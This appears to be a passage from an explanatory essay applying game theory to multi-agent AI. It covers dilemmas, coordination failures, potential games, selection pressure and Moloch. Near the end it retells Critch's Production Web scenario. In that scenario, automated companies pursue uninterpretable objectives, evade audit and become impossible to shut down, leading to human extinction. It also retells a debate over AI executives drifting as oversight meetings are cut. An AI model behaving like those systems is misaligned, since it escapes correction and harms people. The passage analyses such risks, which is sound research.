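An experiment can separate lack of trust from temptation by removing doubt about what the other player will do. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2022) had people play against a robot that they knew would cooperate until betrayed. Players then only had to compare the gain from betrayal with the loss of later cooperation, and in this game cooperating is the better choice whenever δ is above 0.5. Developers could run the same test on AI agents. An agent that cooperates with a predictable partner but not with an unknown one probably lacks trust, and one that betrays the predictable partner is either tempted or planning badly.

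Larger groups need much more trust in each member. If ten hunters must all take part to catch the stag, and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier game, each still needs to be 75 percent sure that all the others will come. If the other nine decide independently, each must be about 97 percent likely to come. With a thousand hunters, the figure is 99.97 percent. Hume similarly observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand cannot.

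The stability test also covers only one actor leaving on purpose, while real actors make mistakes and experiment. Skyrms describes models in which people meet at random, adjust to what works and occasionally switch by chance. Such a population can move between hunting hares and hunting stags, but when chance switches are rare, it hunts hares almost all the time if that is the risk-dominant choice. But if people can learn whom to hunt with, and they change partners faster than strategies, stag hunters find one another, do well and attract imitators.

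### Where repetition stops helping

Repeating a game sustains cooperation only if the players can detect betrayal. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a small experiment by Feinberg and Snyder, with 16 participants, that sometimes replaced a player's payoff with the lowest one, so that a bad result could mean betrayal or bad luck. Players cooperated in 68 percent of their choices when they learned afterwards which payoffs had been changed, and in 21 percent when they did not.

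Detection need not be perfect to support cooperation. In another experiment in the survey, by Matsushima and Toyama, each player received a private signal of what the other had done. Players cooperated in 78 percent of first-round choices when the signal was right 90 percent of the time, and in 44 percent when it was right 60 percent of the time. The lower figure is about the rate predicted from the pooled data for people who play only once.

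The same actors must also keep meeting, or new partners must learn of past betrayals. An actor that can move on to partners who know nothing of its past has little to lose by cheating each of them. Theorists have shown that cooperation can continue when partners change if group members punish betrayals of others. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, stresses that the scope for such cooperation depends on who meets whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments they can use.

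Finally, the players must value future payoffs enough. If δ is below 0.5, the repeated game with these payoffs is still a prisoner's dilemma. Even patient players will defect from the start if they know which round is last. Nobody can punish a betrayal in that round, so both defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. A betrayal that leaves the other player unable to retaliate has the same effect as a final round.

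Even when all these conditions hold, the players may disagree about the terms. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* points out that a repeated dilemma usually has several good equilibria that favour different players. At δ = 0.9, two players who always cooperate get 30 each. They could also sustain a pattern where B defects every second round while A always cooperates, which gives A 15.8 and B 39.5. Both arrangements beat constant defection, which gives each player 10, but if A insists on equal terms and B on the lopsided ones, they may end up with constant defection. That is still a coordination failure in the narrow sense, but telling A and B to trust each other will not resolve it.

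Talking beforehand may help players trust each other and agree on terms. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) proposes a different critical value of δ for players who can communicate before choosing their strategies. Andres found this value useful for predicting cooperation in laboratory experiments. The thresholds in the table above may therefore be a poor guide to how agents behave when they can exchange messages.

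### Binding commitments

Betraying a cooperator gains a player 2 in this dilemma (5 instead of 3), so cooperation becomes stable once the betrayer stands to lose more than 2 as a result. In the repeated game at δ = 0.75, a betrayer loses 2 in each of three further rounds on average, or 6 in all. A binding commitment can impose a large enough loss in a single round, for example through a fine.

Suppose both players deposit 3 with a third party, which keeps the deposit of anyone who defects against a cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator then pays 2 instead of 5, while mutual defection still pays 1. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which cooperating is worthwhile if the other player is at least 50 percent likely to cooperate. If the third party instead keeps the deposit of anyone who defects at all, cooperating is best whatever the other player does, so neither needs to trust the other.

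Getting both players to sign can be easy if the scheme takes effect only when both have signed. A player who signs then gets 3 if the other signs too, and otherwise gets the 1 it would have had anyway. Making the commitment binding is harder, because Piper's objection applies to any agreement that the players themselves must enforce. The third party has to notice defections and be willing to keep the money. Hammond and colleagues list the difficulty of making credible commitments among the factors that can stop AI agents from reaching outcomes that would benefit them all. They also warn that the power to commit can be used for threats and extortion, and can lock an agent into a mistake.

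The possibility of such a scheme does not turn every dilemma into a coordination failure, because each player still gains by defecting while nobody holds the deposits. It makes sense to classify the game as it stands and then treat the scheme as a possible remedy.

### When the payoff estimates are wrong

The test is reliable only if the payoffs used in it are accurate. An analyst who considers only a single round of a long relationship will repeat the Foole's mistake and see a prisoner's dilemma where there is a stag hunt. Overestimating how long the relationship will last, or how easily the actors can detect betrayal, leads to the opposite mistake.

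Small errors matter most when δ is close to the minimum at which cooperation can last. At δ = 0.55, cooperation can last if the temptation payoff is 5. If the true payoff is 5.5, however, δ must be at least 0.56, so the players are in a dilemma after all. At δ = 0.75, the same error only raises the chance that the other player will cooperate, which a player needs in order to cooperate, from 20 percent to 22 percent.

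It therefore helps to work out how far an estimate would have to move to change the diagnosis. In the job queue, the diagnosis changes at 30 accepted jobs for a lone flooder. An estimate of 80 can be badly wrong without affecting the diagnosis, but an estimate of 28 that might be off by five leaves it uncertain, because the true number could be on either side of 30. The same applies to competition between AI laboratories, where the value of finishing first is hard to estimate.

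When the estimates don't settle whether a situation is a dilemma or a coordination failure, it helps to consider the harm each mistake could do. If people treat a dilemma as a coordination failure and rely on an announcement, the actors who believe it may cooperate alone and get the worst payoff. If they treat a coordination failure as a dilemma, they may pay for enforcement that nobody needs. They may also convince the actors that the others will defect, which is how Elster's willing taxpayers came to evade their taxes.

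## Finding out what is being optimised

An analyst can also use the payoffs collected for the stability test to check whether the actors' separate choices push the group towards a higher score on one common measure. In some games the analyst can write that measure down exactly, but in others it doesn't exist or explains little.

### Potential games

In a potential game, a function called the potential rises by exactly an actor's gain when that actor alone changes its choice. If actors keep making changes that benefit themselves, the potential keeps rising until they reach an equilibrium, even if none of them knows the potential exists.

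The economist Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every congestion game has a potential. In a congestion game, actors choose among shared resources, such as roads, and how good each one is to use depends on how many actors use it. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996 that every finite potential game is equivalent to a congestion game.

We can calculate a potential by giving one outcome the value 0, changing one actor's choice at a time, and adding that actor's gain. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, starting from joint cooperation at 0. If A defects, A's payoff rises from 3 to 5, so the potential rises to 2. If B then defects, B's payoff rises from 0 to 1, so the potential rises to 3.

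| | Potential | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 6 |
| One defects | 2 | 5 |
| Both defect | 3 | 2 |

The only peak of the potential is at joint defection, where the total payoff is lowest. Larger dilemmas can work the same way. *Potential Games*, a set of lecture slides, gives the intuition that in a dilemma with many players the potential "counts the number of defecting players". In the example of the 100 fishing crews, each crew that extends its hours lowers every crew's payoff by 0.1. It still makes a net gain of 4.9 for itself, but the total payoff falls by 5. When all 100 crews have extended their hours, the potential has risen by 490 and the total payoff has fallen by 500.

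The potential of a stag hunt has two peaks. In the repeated dilemma with payoffs of 12, 3, 8 and 4, we can set the potential to 0 when both players always defect. If one player switches to cooperating, they lose 1 and the potential falls to −1. If the second player then switches too, the second player gains 4 and the potential rises to 3. Two players who always defect are therefore on the lower peak, where either would lose by switching alone.

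In a potential game, a social dilemma like this one has a potential function whose only peak is at a collectively harmful outcome. In a coordination failure in the narrow sense, a better outcome is also a peak, but the actors are not at that peak.

But the better outcome is not always the higher peak. In the original hunt, where a stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare 3, the potential is 0 when both hunt hares, −3 when only one does and −2 when both hunt the stag. Hunting hares is the higher peak because a hunter loses 3 by waiting alone for a stag but only 1 by abandoning a joint stag hunt. In games with two players and two options, where both face the same payoffs, the higher peak is always the risk-dominant choice.

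The height of the peaks matters when actors sometimes make mistakes. Suppose one actor at a time reconsiders, and picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's payoff and a higher β means fewer mistakes. This process is called log-linear learning. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Priority Coordination Games*, note that in a potential game, the long-run share of time the group spends in each outcome is proportional to e^(βφ), where φ is the potential. With β = 2, the hunters would both chase hares about 98 percent of the time, and the players of the repeated dilemma would both cooperate more than 99 percent of the time.

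### Pigou's two roads

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou gave an example that makes it easy to compare the potential with what society wants. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) uses a version in which many drivers travel between the same two places by one of two roads. The first road always takes one hour, and the second takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it.

The second road is never slower than the first, and it is faster unless everyone is on it. So all the drivers take it, and each spends an hour. If half of them used each road, those on the first would still spend an hour, but those on the second would spend only half an hour, so the average would be 45 minutes.

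The average travel time is x² + 1 − x, because a share x of the drivers spend x hours each and the rest spend one. The potential is x²/2 + 1 − x. Drivers want shorter travel times, so their choices lower the potential. The x²/2 comes from adding drivers to the second road one after another and counting the travel time each faces on joining, but not the delay each causes to drivers already there.

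| Share on the second road | Potential | Average travel time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The drivers' choices lower both the potential and the average journey time until the share reaches one half. Beyond that point, the potential keeps falling while the average journey gets longer, which is the pattern Goodhart's law describes.

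The even split fails the stability test, because any driver on the first road could save half an hour by switching. The drivers are therefore in a social dilemma. They could all do better by taking turns on the faster road, which would give each an average of 45 minutes, but on any given day the drivers due to take the slow road would be tempted to switch.

The gap between the two functions also limits how bad the equilibrium can be. Roughgarden proves that if the total travel time on each road is never more than γ times that road's part of the potential, total travel time at equilibrium is at most γ times the lowest possible total. In Pigou's example γ is 2, and the equilibrium total is 4/3 of the lowest possible. If the second road instead takes x¹⁰ hours, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full, γ is 11. Drivers still average an hour at equilibrium, but the lowest possible average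 is 0.28 hours, so selfish driving takes 3.5 times as long as it needs to.

Adding a road can make everyone's journey longer, as in Braess's paradox, which Roughgarden also describes. Suppose there are two routes, each with a wide stretch that always takes an hour and a narrow one that takes as many hours as the share of drivers on it. Half the drivers take each route, and everyone spends an hour and a half. Then the authorities build an instant link that lets drivers use both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones. Everyone does so, and the journey now takes two hours. The potential, which the drivers' choices jointly minimise, has fallen from 1.25 to 1 even though every driver is worse off.

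### When there is no potential

Many games have no potential function. An analyst can test for one by following a series of moves, made by one player at a time, that ends where it began, and adding up what each player gains from their own moves. In a potential game the sum is always zero, because the potential has returned to its starting value.

*Potential Games* changes one payoff in a prisoner's dilemma to show how easily a game can lack an exact potential. Both players get 2 if they cooperate, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. But when both defect, A gets 1 and B gets 2. If A defects, then B defects, then A returns to cooperation and then B does too, the gains to the player who moves are 1, 2, −1 and −1. These add up to 1, and an exact potential would require 0. Each player still does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The game also still has an ordinal potential,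 which only has to rise when the player who moves gains, and its maximum is still at joint defection. The lack of an exact potential therefore doesn't change the diagnosis here.

In other games, there is no peak. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would gain by switching. Roughgarden gives a traffic example in which two players each send all their traffic along a single path. One has twice as much traffic as the other, and with certain travel times, whenever one changes path, the other has a reason to change too, without end. If both had the same amount of traffic, an equilibrium would exist.

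Most games are somewhere in between. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) shows how to split any finite game's payoffs into three parts. In the potential part, a common measure can reproduce the actors' incentives. In the harmonic part, the incentives run in circles, as in matching pennies. The nonstrategic part affects how well off actors are, but not what any of them gains by changing its own choice.

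In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) define a game's "potentialness" as p/(p + h), where p is the size of the potential part of the incentives and h is the size of the harmonic part. The prisoner's dilemma scores 1 and matching pennies 0. They generated a million games with random payoffs for each of several sizes, and found that the average score fell as they added players or options. Learning algorithms rarely converged in games that scored below 0.4 and usually did in those above 0.6. Random payoffs are a poor guide to real situations, which have more structure, but the drop in average score is a reason not to assume that a large group of agents is optimising any one thing.

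Lin and colleagues measured what a common objective leaves out when vehicles compete for priority. Each vehicle at a junction without signals announces a priority level, and those with higher levels go first. In the smallest case, two vehicles each announce "low" or "high", and vehicle 0 goes first if they tie. When both announce "low", vehicle 1 gains one place by switching to "high", and vehicle 0 then regains its place by also switching to "high". Vehicle 1 and then vehicle 0 can return to "low" without losing a place. The gains around this loop add up to 2 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential.

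With eight vehicles, each in conflict with four others, the best common objective leaves out exactly one fifth of the incentives, measured by their squares, which corresponds to a potentialness of about 0.67. The missing fifth reflects a conflict over who goes first, which a common objective cannot represent because one vehicle's gain is another's loss. Even so, the vehicles always settle eventually if they change their level only when they gain by it. Lin and colleagues conclude that leaving out the missing part does not harm predictions of where such vehicles end up, but harms any model that depends on the size of their incentives.

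### When the potential only restates the incentives

Even an exact potential does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Suppose each player in the earlier prisoner's dilemma gets an extra 6 whenever the other defects.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 6, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 6 | 7, 7 |

A still gains 2 by defecting if B cooperates and 1 if B defects, and the same goes for B. The potential still takes the values 0, 2 and 3 and still peaks at joint defection, but that is now the best outcome for both players. The extra 6 belongs to the nonstrategic part of the payoffs. Candogan and colleagues show that changing this part can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto-efficient outcomes, where no player can do better without another doing worse. An analyst who knows only the potential therefore cannot tell whether its peak is good or bad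 for the players.

A more basic objection is that the potential is derived from the payoffs and adds no new cause. Nobody chose x²/2 + 1 − x as a target for drivers. Saying that they minimise it is shorthand for each driver taking the quicker road. The formula helps to find the equilibria and measure how far they are from the best outcome, but "optimisation pressure" and "social dilemma" describe the same incentives here.

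The labels "coordination failure" and "optimisation pressure" can be distinguished when the measure being optimised exists independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain, as a sales target or a training score does. Such a measure has been written down, and somebody could change it and see whether the behaviour changes. If an analyst can find one, blaming optimisation pressure is a claim that could turn out to be false.

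### Manheim's imperfect measures

Manheim's taxonomy starts from measures of this kind. Each agent pursues a goal by trying to raise a metric that imperfectly represents it. He defines a multi-agent optimisation failure as a case in which other agents' actions lead an agent that could do well in some circumstances to damage its own results. This happens either because its metric stops matching its goal or because the relationship it has learned between actions, metric and goal changes.

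Manheim thinks such failures are unavoidable in complex systems, because every agent relies on a simplified model that has to include the other agents. He uses poker to show how fast the difficulty grows. Even without betting, a two-player game has about 2.8 trillion possible situations, and a three-player game has over a thousand times as many. With betting, each player also has to work out what the others' bets reveal and whether they are bluffing.

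Three of his five types of failure involve an opponent who exploits an agent's metric, feeds it misleading data or tampers with the system it runs on. The opponent wants those harms, so the earlier check for intention rules them out. The other two types, accidental steering and coordination failure, can happen without an opponent.

Manheim defines accidental steering as several agents changing a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, which creates the same kind of failure that a single agent can cause by pushing a metric too far. In his simplest model, a metric matches the goal up to some threshold, beyond which raising it does damage, and the agents can push it past that threshold only together.

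In a second model, each agent sees and controls only its own variable. Suppose five agents share a goal whose value is 20 plus the sum of their variables if that sum is at most 10, and 20 minus the sum if it is higher. If each agent sets its variable to 2, the sum is 10 and the goal's value is 30. If each raises its variable to 3, the sum is 15 and the goal's value drops to 5, although every agent's metric has risen by half.

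The result of the stability test depends on what the analyst enters as the payoff. If the payoff is the goal, a sum of 10 is stable, because any agent that moved away from it would lower the goal. If the payoff is the metric, every agent gains by pushing further. The harm would not even appear in a table of metrics, since all five agents score better than before. It is therefore worth making both tables whenever agents pursue a goal through a score.

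Agents that knew about the threshold and could see the sum would bring it back to 10 on their own. If one cut its variable from 3 to 0, the goal would rise from 5 to 8. If another then cut its variable from 3 to 1, the sum would return to 10 and the goal to 30. Each cut helps the agent that makes it, so these agents need better information or a better metric, and nobody has to stop them from cheating.

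Manheim's examples of this failure include two automated sellers on Amazon whose pricing rules reacted to each other and raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Another is overfishing across several regions, where each group sees only its local fish and the whole population collapses if the total catch exceeds some limit. He calls the overfishing case a "type of coordination failure", even though he lists it under accidental steering. He notes that fishing groups are usually selfish, unlike the collaborating agents in his model. That changes the diagnosis, because a selfish group might keep fishing even if it could see the total catch.

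Manheim's separate category of coordination failure covers agents that "clash despite having potentially compatible goals". In the main model, described earlier, agents spend part of their money on capturing shares of a resource and have less left to use it. Their goals depend on what everyone achieves with the resource, but each also wants a larger share as a means to its goal. Manheim attributes the waste to a conflict between these instrumental goals that neither side anticipates. His example is researchers who would all benefit from progress in every field but spend time applying for grants instead of doing research.

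In a variant of the model, the agents have identical goals but still overspend because they fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues would call this miscoordination. Manheim instead attributes it to agents pushing for shares without an adequate model of one another.

### A contest with an accurate measure

A commenter on Manheim's forum post about the paper said that the coordination failures he describes look like a kind of large prisoner's dilemma, and pointed out that overfishing would still happen even if everyone knew exactly what its effects would be. Manheim replied that he knew some of the related research, and that setting out the connections would be useful but might be a very big project.

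A simple contest shows where the reply is right. Two rivals bid for a prize worth 8. Each gets a share of the prize in proportion to its bid and loses what it bid. If A bids a and B bids b, A's payoff is 8a/(a + b) − a. Economists call this a Tullock contest, and Bichler and colleagues include it among the games they score.

A's best reply to b is √(8b) − b, which equals b when b is 2. At equilibrium, both therefore bid 2, and each receives half the prize for a net payoff of 2. Together they spend 4, which is half the prize, and this is wasted if the bids produce nothing useful. Ten rivals would together spend 7.2, or 90 percent of the prize. With two rivals who can bid only 1 or 2, the payoffs are as follows.

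| | B bids 1 | B bids 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A bids 1 | 3, 3 | 1.67, 3.33 |
| A bids 2 | 3.33, 1.67 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both rivals would prefer that both bid low, but each does better by bidding high whatever the other does. Their payoffs already subtract what they spend, so neither is pursuing a flawed proxy for its goal. Each also predicts the other's bid correctly, yet together they waste half the prize.

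The reply does not fit agents that share a goal. If each rival cared about their joint payoff, 8 − a − b, it would bid as little as possible and want the other to do the same. Such agents waste money only if they don't realise that they share a goal. To decide which case applies, an analyst needs to know what an agent gains from a larger share when its goal counts the loss to the others.

### The sole-owner comparison

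One test is whether the harm would still occur if a single decision maker controlled every actor's choices, kept their present objectives and received all their payoffs. If it would, the objective is at fault; otherwise, the harm depends on having several decision makers.

A single owner of both positions in the prisoner's dilemma would have both cooperate, for a total of 6 instead of 2. One planner for Pigou's roads would split the traffic evenly, and one owner of both rivals in the contest would have no reason to bid more than the minimum. But a single controller rewarded for the sum of the five variables in Manheim's threshold model would push that sum past 10, just as the separate agents did. Putting one agent in charge would help there only if that agent were also given a better measure.

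Anyone making the comparison has to specify whose payoffs the owner receives. The University of Toronto's *Cournot's duopoly model* explains that two competing firms do not maximise their joint profit, and neither did the hog farmers before they formed their cartel. A sole owner of all the farms would raise 40,000 hogs, as the cartel did. This removes the harm that competition does to the farmers, but it creates a harm to buyers that comes from the objective, since profit does not include buyers' payoffs.

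Many real cases have both faults. The ten agents sharing a job queue each get 12 jobs accepted per hour when they all flood it and 30 when they all send slowly. This example would have both faults if flooding were a social dilemma and half the accepted jobs were padding, because the agents' score counted jobs whether or not they were useful. The table shows how many useful jobs the queue would then accept per hour.

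| | Ten separate agents | One controller |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on accepted jobs | 60 | 150 |
| Scored on useful jobs | 120 | 300 |

Putting a single controller in charge would stop only the flooding, and improving the score would stop only the padding. The single controller adds 90 useful jobs under the present score and 180 under the better one, while the better score adds 60 with separate agents and 150 with a single controller. The loss therefore can't be divided into a percentage caused by each fault, because the value of fixing one depends on whether the other has been fixed.

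A sole owner would also avoid the stag hunters' mistake, so the comparison cannot distinguish a narrow coordination failure from a social dilemma. The stability test is still needed for that. If the harm disappears under a sole owner, that does not prove that the separate actors' interests conflict, because the owner has all the information they had between them, and that alone might be enough to prevent the harm. A fairer comparison would first give the separate actors the same information. A sole owner also has no rivals, so the comparison cannot show whether competition has been removing the actors that held back.

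## Testing whether the harm survives a change of actors

To check whether competition has been removing the actors that held back, an analyst can imagine replacing the current actors with others in the same roles. If the harm would return, the cause lies in the actors' situation, and replacing a reckless manager or a badly trained model will not help for long. Otherwise, the cause was probably something about the old actors, such as unusual aims.

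This replacement test is mainly useful for spotting selection, which can make a group behave worse even though none of its members changes.

### How a careless minority takes over

Suppose careless firms have 1 percent of a market and careful firms have the other 99 percent. Skipping safety checks lets the careless firms charge less, so their sales grow 5 percent faster in each period. The ratio of careless to careful sales starts at 1/99 and rises by a factor of 1.05 each time. Careless firms have half the market when the ratio reaches 1, which takes

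ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 periods.

If they grow 20 percent faster, it takes about 25 periods.

| Periods | Careless firms' share if they grow 5% faster | Share if they grow 20% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 25 | 3% | 49% |
| 50 | 10% | 99% |
| 100 | 57% | over 99.9% |

If careful firms cause one accident per thousand sales and careless firms cause five, the market's accident rate rises from 1.04 to 3 per thousand as the careless firms' share of sales grows from 1% to 50%. This happens even if no firm changes how it operates.

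Removing careless firms only delays the result. If a regulator waits until they hold half the market, then closes enough of them to cut their combined sales by nine tenths, the remaining careless firms regain half the market after another 47 periods. Their share would stop rising only if they lost their growth advantage.

The process requires firms to differ in lasting ways that are linked to their growth. A market of identical careful firms that never changed would stay safe, but a few careless entrants would be enough to start the process. It can also work if firms copy whichever competitor is doing best.

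### Moloch

The best-known statement of this idea is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. The title refers to a poem in which Allen Ginsberg blames the ugliness of civilisation on a god called Moloch. Alexander uses the name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it, but stresses that no such agent exists.

According to the essay, actors who compete on one measure eventually find they can score higher by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others copy them or die out. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the thing they sacrificed is gone.

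Jonah Wilberg points out in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* that only some of Alexander's examples fit that description. In one that does, the first rats to reach an unspoiled island have plenty to eat and spend their time making art, but rats that put all their effort into survival gradually outnumber them, and the art disappears. Similarly, companies that want to pay fair wages lose their market to companies that don't, and cancer cells outgrow healthy cells until the body dies.

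The prisoner's dilemma is also on Alexander's list, but a player who cooperates in it merely gets a lower payoff. Nobody dies out, and nothing goes on getting worse. Wilberg therefore suggests modelling Moloch as a large population whose members meet in random pairs, play the prisoner's dilemma, and reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. The share of each type then changes at a rate equal to the share itself times the gap between that type's payoff and the population's average. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the share p of cooperators changes at the rate

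dp/dt = −p(1 − p)(1 + p).

As in the earlier example of copying, defectors become more common in any mixed population, and the average payoff falls from nearly 3 towards 1. Wilberg accepts that cooperation can still survive if players meet repeatedly, and adds that it can also survive if they mostly meet their neighbours.

The art-loving rats also differ from players in a dilemma because a rat that loves art might be worse off, by its own standards, if it gave up art to have more offspring. Even if it never gives up art, its kind will still disappear. Selection can therefore remove a way of life that none of its followers had reason to abandon.

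The essay also contains a plain social dilemma. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit by $1, so without filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700. But if one farm disconnects its filter, it earns $999 and the others earn $699. Like the fishing crews, farmers who foresaw the result would still disconnect their filters, even if no farm ever closed and nobody copied anyone. In Alexander's version they do copy the richer farmer, which leads to the same result.

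Copying and self-interest can also lead to different results. Suppose the lake has only two farms, and each unfiltered farm lowers both farms' profits by $400.

| | B filters | B does not filter |
|---|---|---|
| A filters | 700, 700 | 300, 600 |
| A does not filter | 600, 300 | 200, 200 |

Each farmer now earns more by filtering, whatever the other does. The stability test would reveal no problem, since the only equilibrium is for both to filter. But a farm without a filter always earns $300 more than a farm with one on the same lake. If the farmers copy whoever earns more, and one of them disconnects a filter by mistake, the other will copy the mistake and both will end up with $200 each. Either could gain $100 by reconnecting, but would then earn less than the other and copy it again. The harm comes from the rule of copying the local leader, since each farmer would earn more by filtering.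 If they compared themselves with farms on other lakes, they would see pairs with filters earning $700 each and might copy those instead.

Alexander's opening example is a narrow coordination failure. Everyone in an imaginary country must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks, and must help to kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Citizens obey because they expect the others to enforce the rules. If they all stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, describes how the system might end. A family agrees over dinner that the rules are absurd, its members don't report one another, and the agreement spreads from friend to friend. As in the stag hunt, the citizens lack only confidence in one another, but talking would not remove a fish farmer's reason to disconnect a filter.

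Some writers nevertheless put all these cases under one heading. *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks* defines its subject as selection pressures that drive short-sighted behaviour, and gives "coordination problems" and "social dilemmas" as other names for it. The electric-shock country does not fit this definition, because nobody there grows or spreads by obeying.

In *Meditations on Mot*, Richard Ngo questions whether Moloch explains anything. He compares it to inventing a god called Mot and blaming him for every disease that nobody has yet cured. A lack of technology is the condition people start from, and Ngo thinks the same is true of a lack of coordination. The objection works against using Moloch as a name for dilemmas in general, since the name adds nothing to an explanation based on the payoffs. It works less well against the examples of selection, where a difference in growth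 is a cause that people could measure and perhaps remove.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* questions how strong selection is in practice. It argues that real firms seldom face perfect competition, so many can afford to do more than maximise profit. Firms can also look ahead and learn from one another, whereas evolution works only on what has already survived. The paper's examples include PayPal and X.com, two payment companies that merged in 2000 because their founders feared that a financial crash would ruin both before either could win.

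Weak competition slows the process. If careless firms grow only 0.5 percent faster, they need about 920 periods to reach half the market. Foresight is less reliable, since it would not stop the fish farmers. The merger worked because it put both companies under one owner. That is not always possible and, as with the hog farmers' cartel, may not be good for customers.

### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

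The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) applied similar reasoning to AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to play out the same way regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. Critch adds that persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to leave it.

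His main example, the Production Web, is a story about how such a process could lead to human extinction without any single AI system or company being responsible.

1. Researchers publish a method that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies use it to sell software that automates most of a manager's job.
2. Companies that don't automate begin to fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.
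3. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another. They include suppliers of materials, construction firms, utilities, and factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually they need no input from companies outside this web, and within a few years most of them have replaced all their workers.
4. Each company roughly maximises production in its own industry. Its actual objective is a large set of numbers inside its software that nobody can interpret, left over from early training for productive business practices.
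5. People enjoy a flood of cheap goods. The companies stop using banks because they are too slow, which leaves regulators without records to audit. Since consumers are gaining, nobody can easily show a court that the companies are doing harm.
6. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies and can't shut them down. Production uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

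Critch then changes the actors. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to avoid being left behind, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries must follow or lose influence. A faster version begins with software organisations that trade in a digital currency. Every version ends the same way. Critch thinks this is because competitive pressure acts as a control loop that keeps replacing slower ways of producing things with faster ones.

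These variations apply the replacement test to a story. They clarify the idea but aren't evidence for it, because Critch wrote all the endings. The story also combines several mechanisms. Companies that refuse to automate lose ground, which is selection. Companies that automate to keep up and countries that relax their rules are responding to incentives, and both groups may be in a social dilemma.

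Critch regards explanations in terms of agents and in terms of processes as complementary, like biology and chemistry. The first suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against sidelining people, and the second suggests reducing competitive pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He thinks both remedies may be necessary.

### Why would well-behaved companies drift?

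In the comments on the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the story assumes a serious bargaining failure without explaining it. Christiano agreed that competition would make companies automate, trade and produce efficiently, but argued that a company serving its shareholders would do the same. At some point, the companies must start using their resources in ways that shareholders would reject, and the story leaves out who makes that decision and why. If the machines want to benefit shareholders, the ending is a disaster by the machines' own standards, so they have good reason to negotiate a way to avoid it.

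Critch agreed that it was a bargaining failure and said that the post should have used the term more often. In his more detailed account, each company's automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer, even after the chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law discourages competitors from making one.

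This is a social dilemma between boards, and it explains the drift even if every machine obeys. A single owner of all the companies could keep the meetings without losing business to anyone. Christiano replied that the machine is still misaligned, because it keeps people happy with each decision while moving further from what they really want, which is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree and called the machine highly but imperfectly aligned.

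Christiano and Critch also disagreed about the size of the competitive advantage, which matters more for the replacement test. Christiano thought that protecting human interests would be only a slight competitive disadvantage. He gave the example of someone who saves 95 percent of their income in an economy where the average is 99 percent, and estimated that their share of the economy would fall by about half by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point. Critch expected small advantages to add up, especially if companies that care about people try to keep their influence by investing in, or copying, those that care only about power.

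Under the growth formula, companies without board meetings go from 1 percent of the market to half in about 94 periods if the meetings slow a company's growth by 5 percent per period, and in about 4,600 if they slow it by 0.1 percent. How long that is depends on whether a period is a day or a year. In their exchange, Critch and Christiano identified the important quantity, which is how much oversight slows growth, but neither had measured it.

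Another participant pointed out that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and argued that these governments would have the motive and the means to negotiate if their AI advisers honestly warned them that they were heading for extinction. Critch was less confident, and estimated at least a 10 percent chance that competition of this kind between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century.

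Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the story needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and would not be very plausible if AI systems reliably did what people wanted or if people coordinated well. Critch agreed. If the catastrophe requires both failures, removing either would prevent it, and there is no point in asking which is the real cause. The shared job queue was different, because flooding and a bad score each wasted jobs even without the other. Shah guessed that additional technical research would do more good on alignment than on coordination, but he thought a researcher's own interests should count for more in choosing between them.

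### Training models to win over an audience

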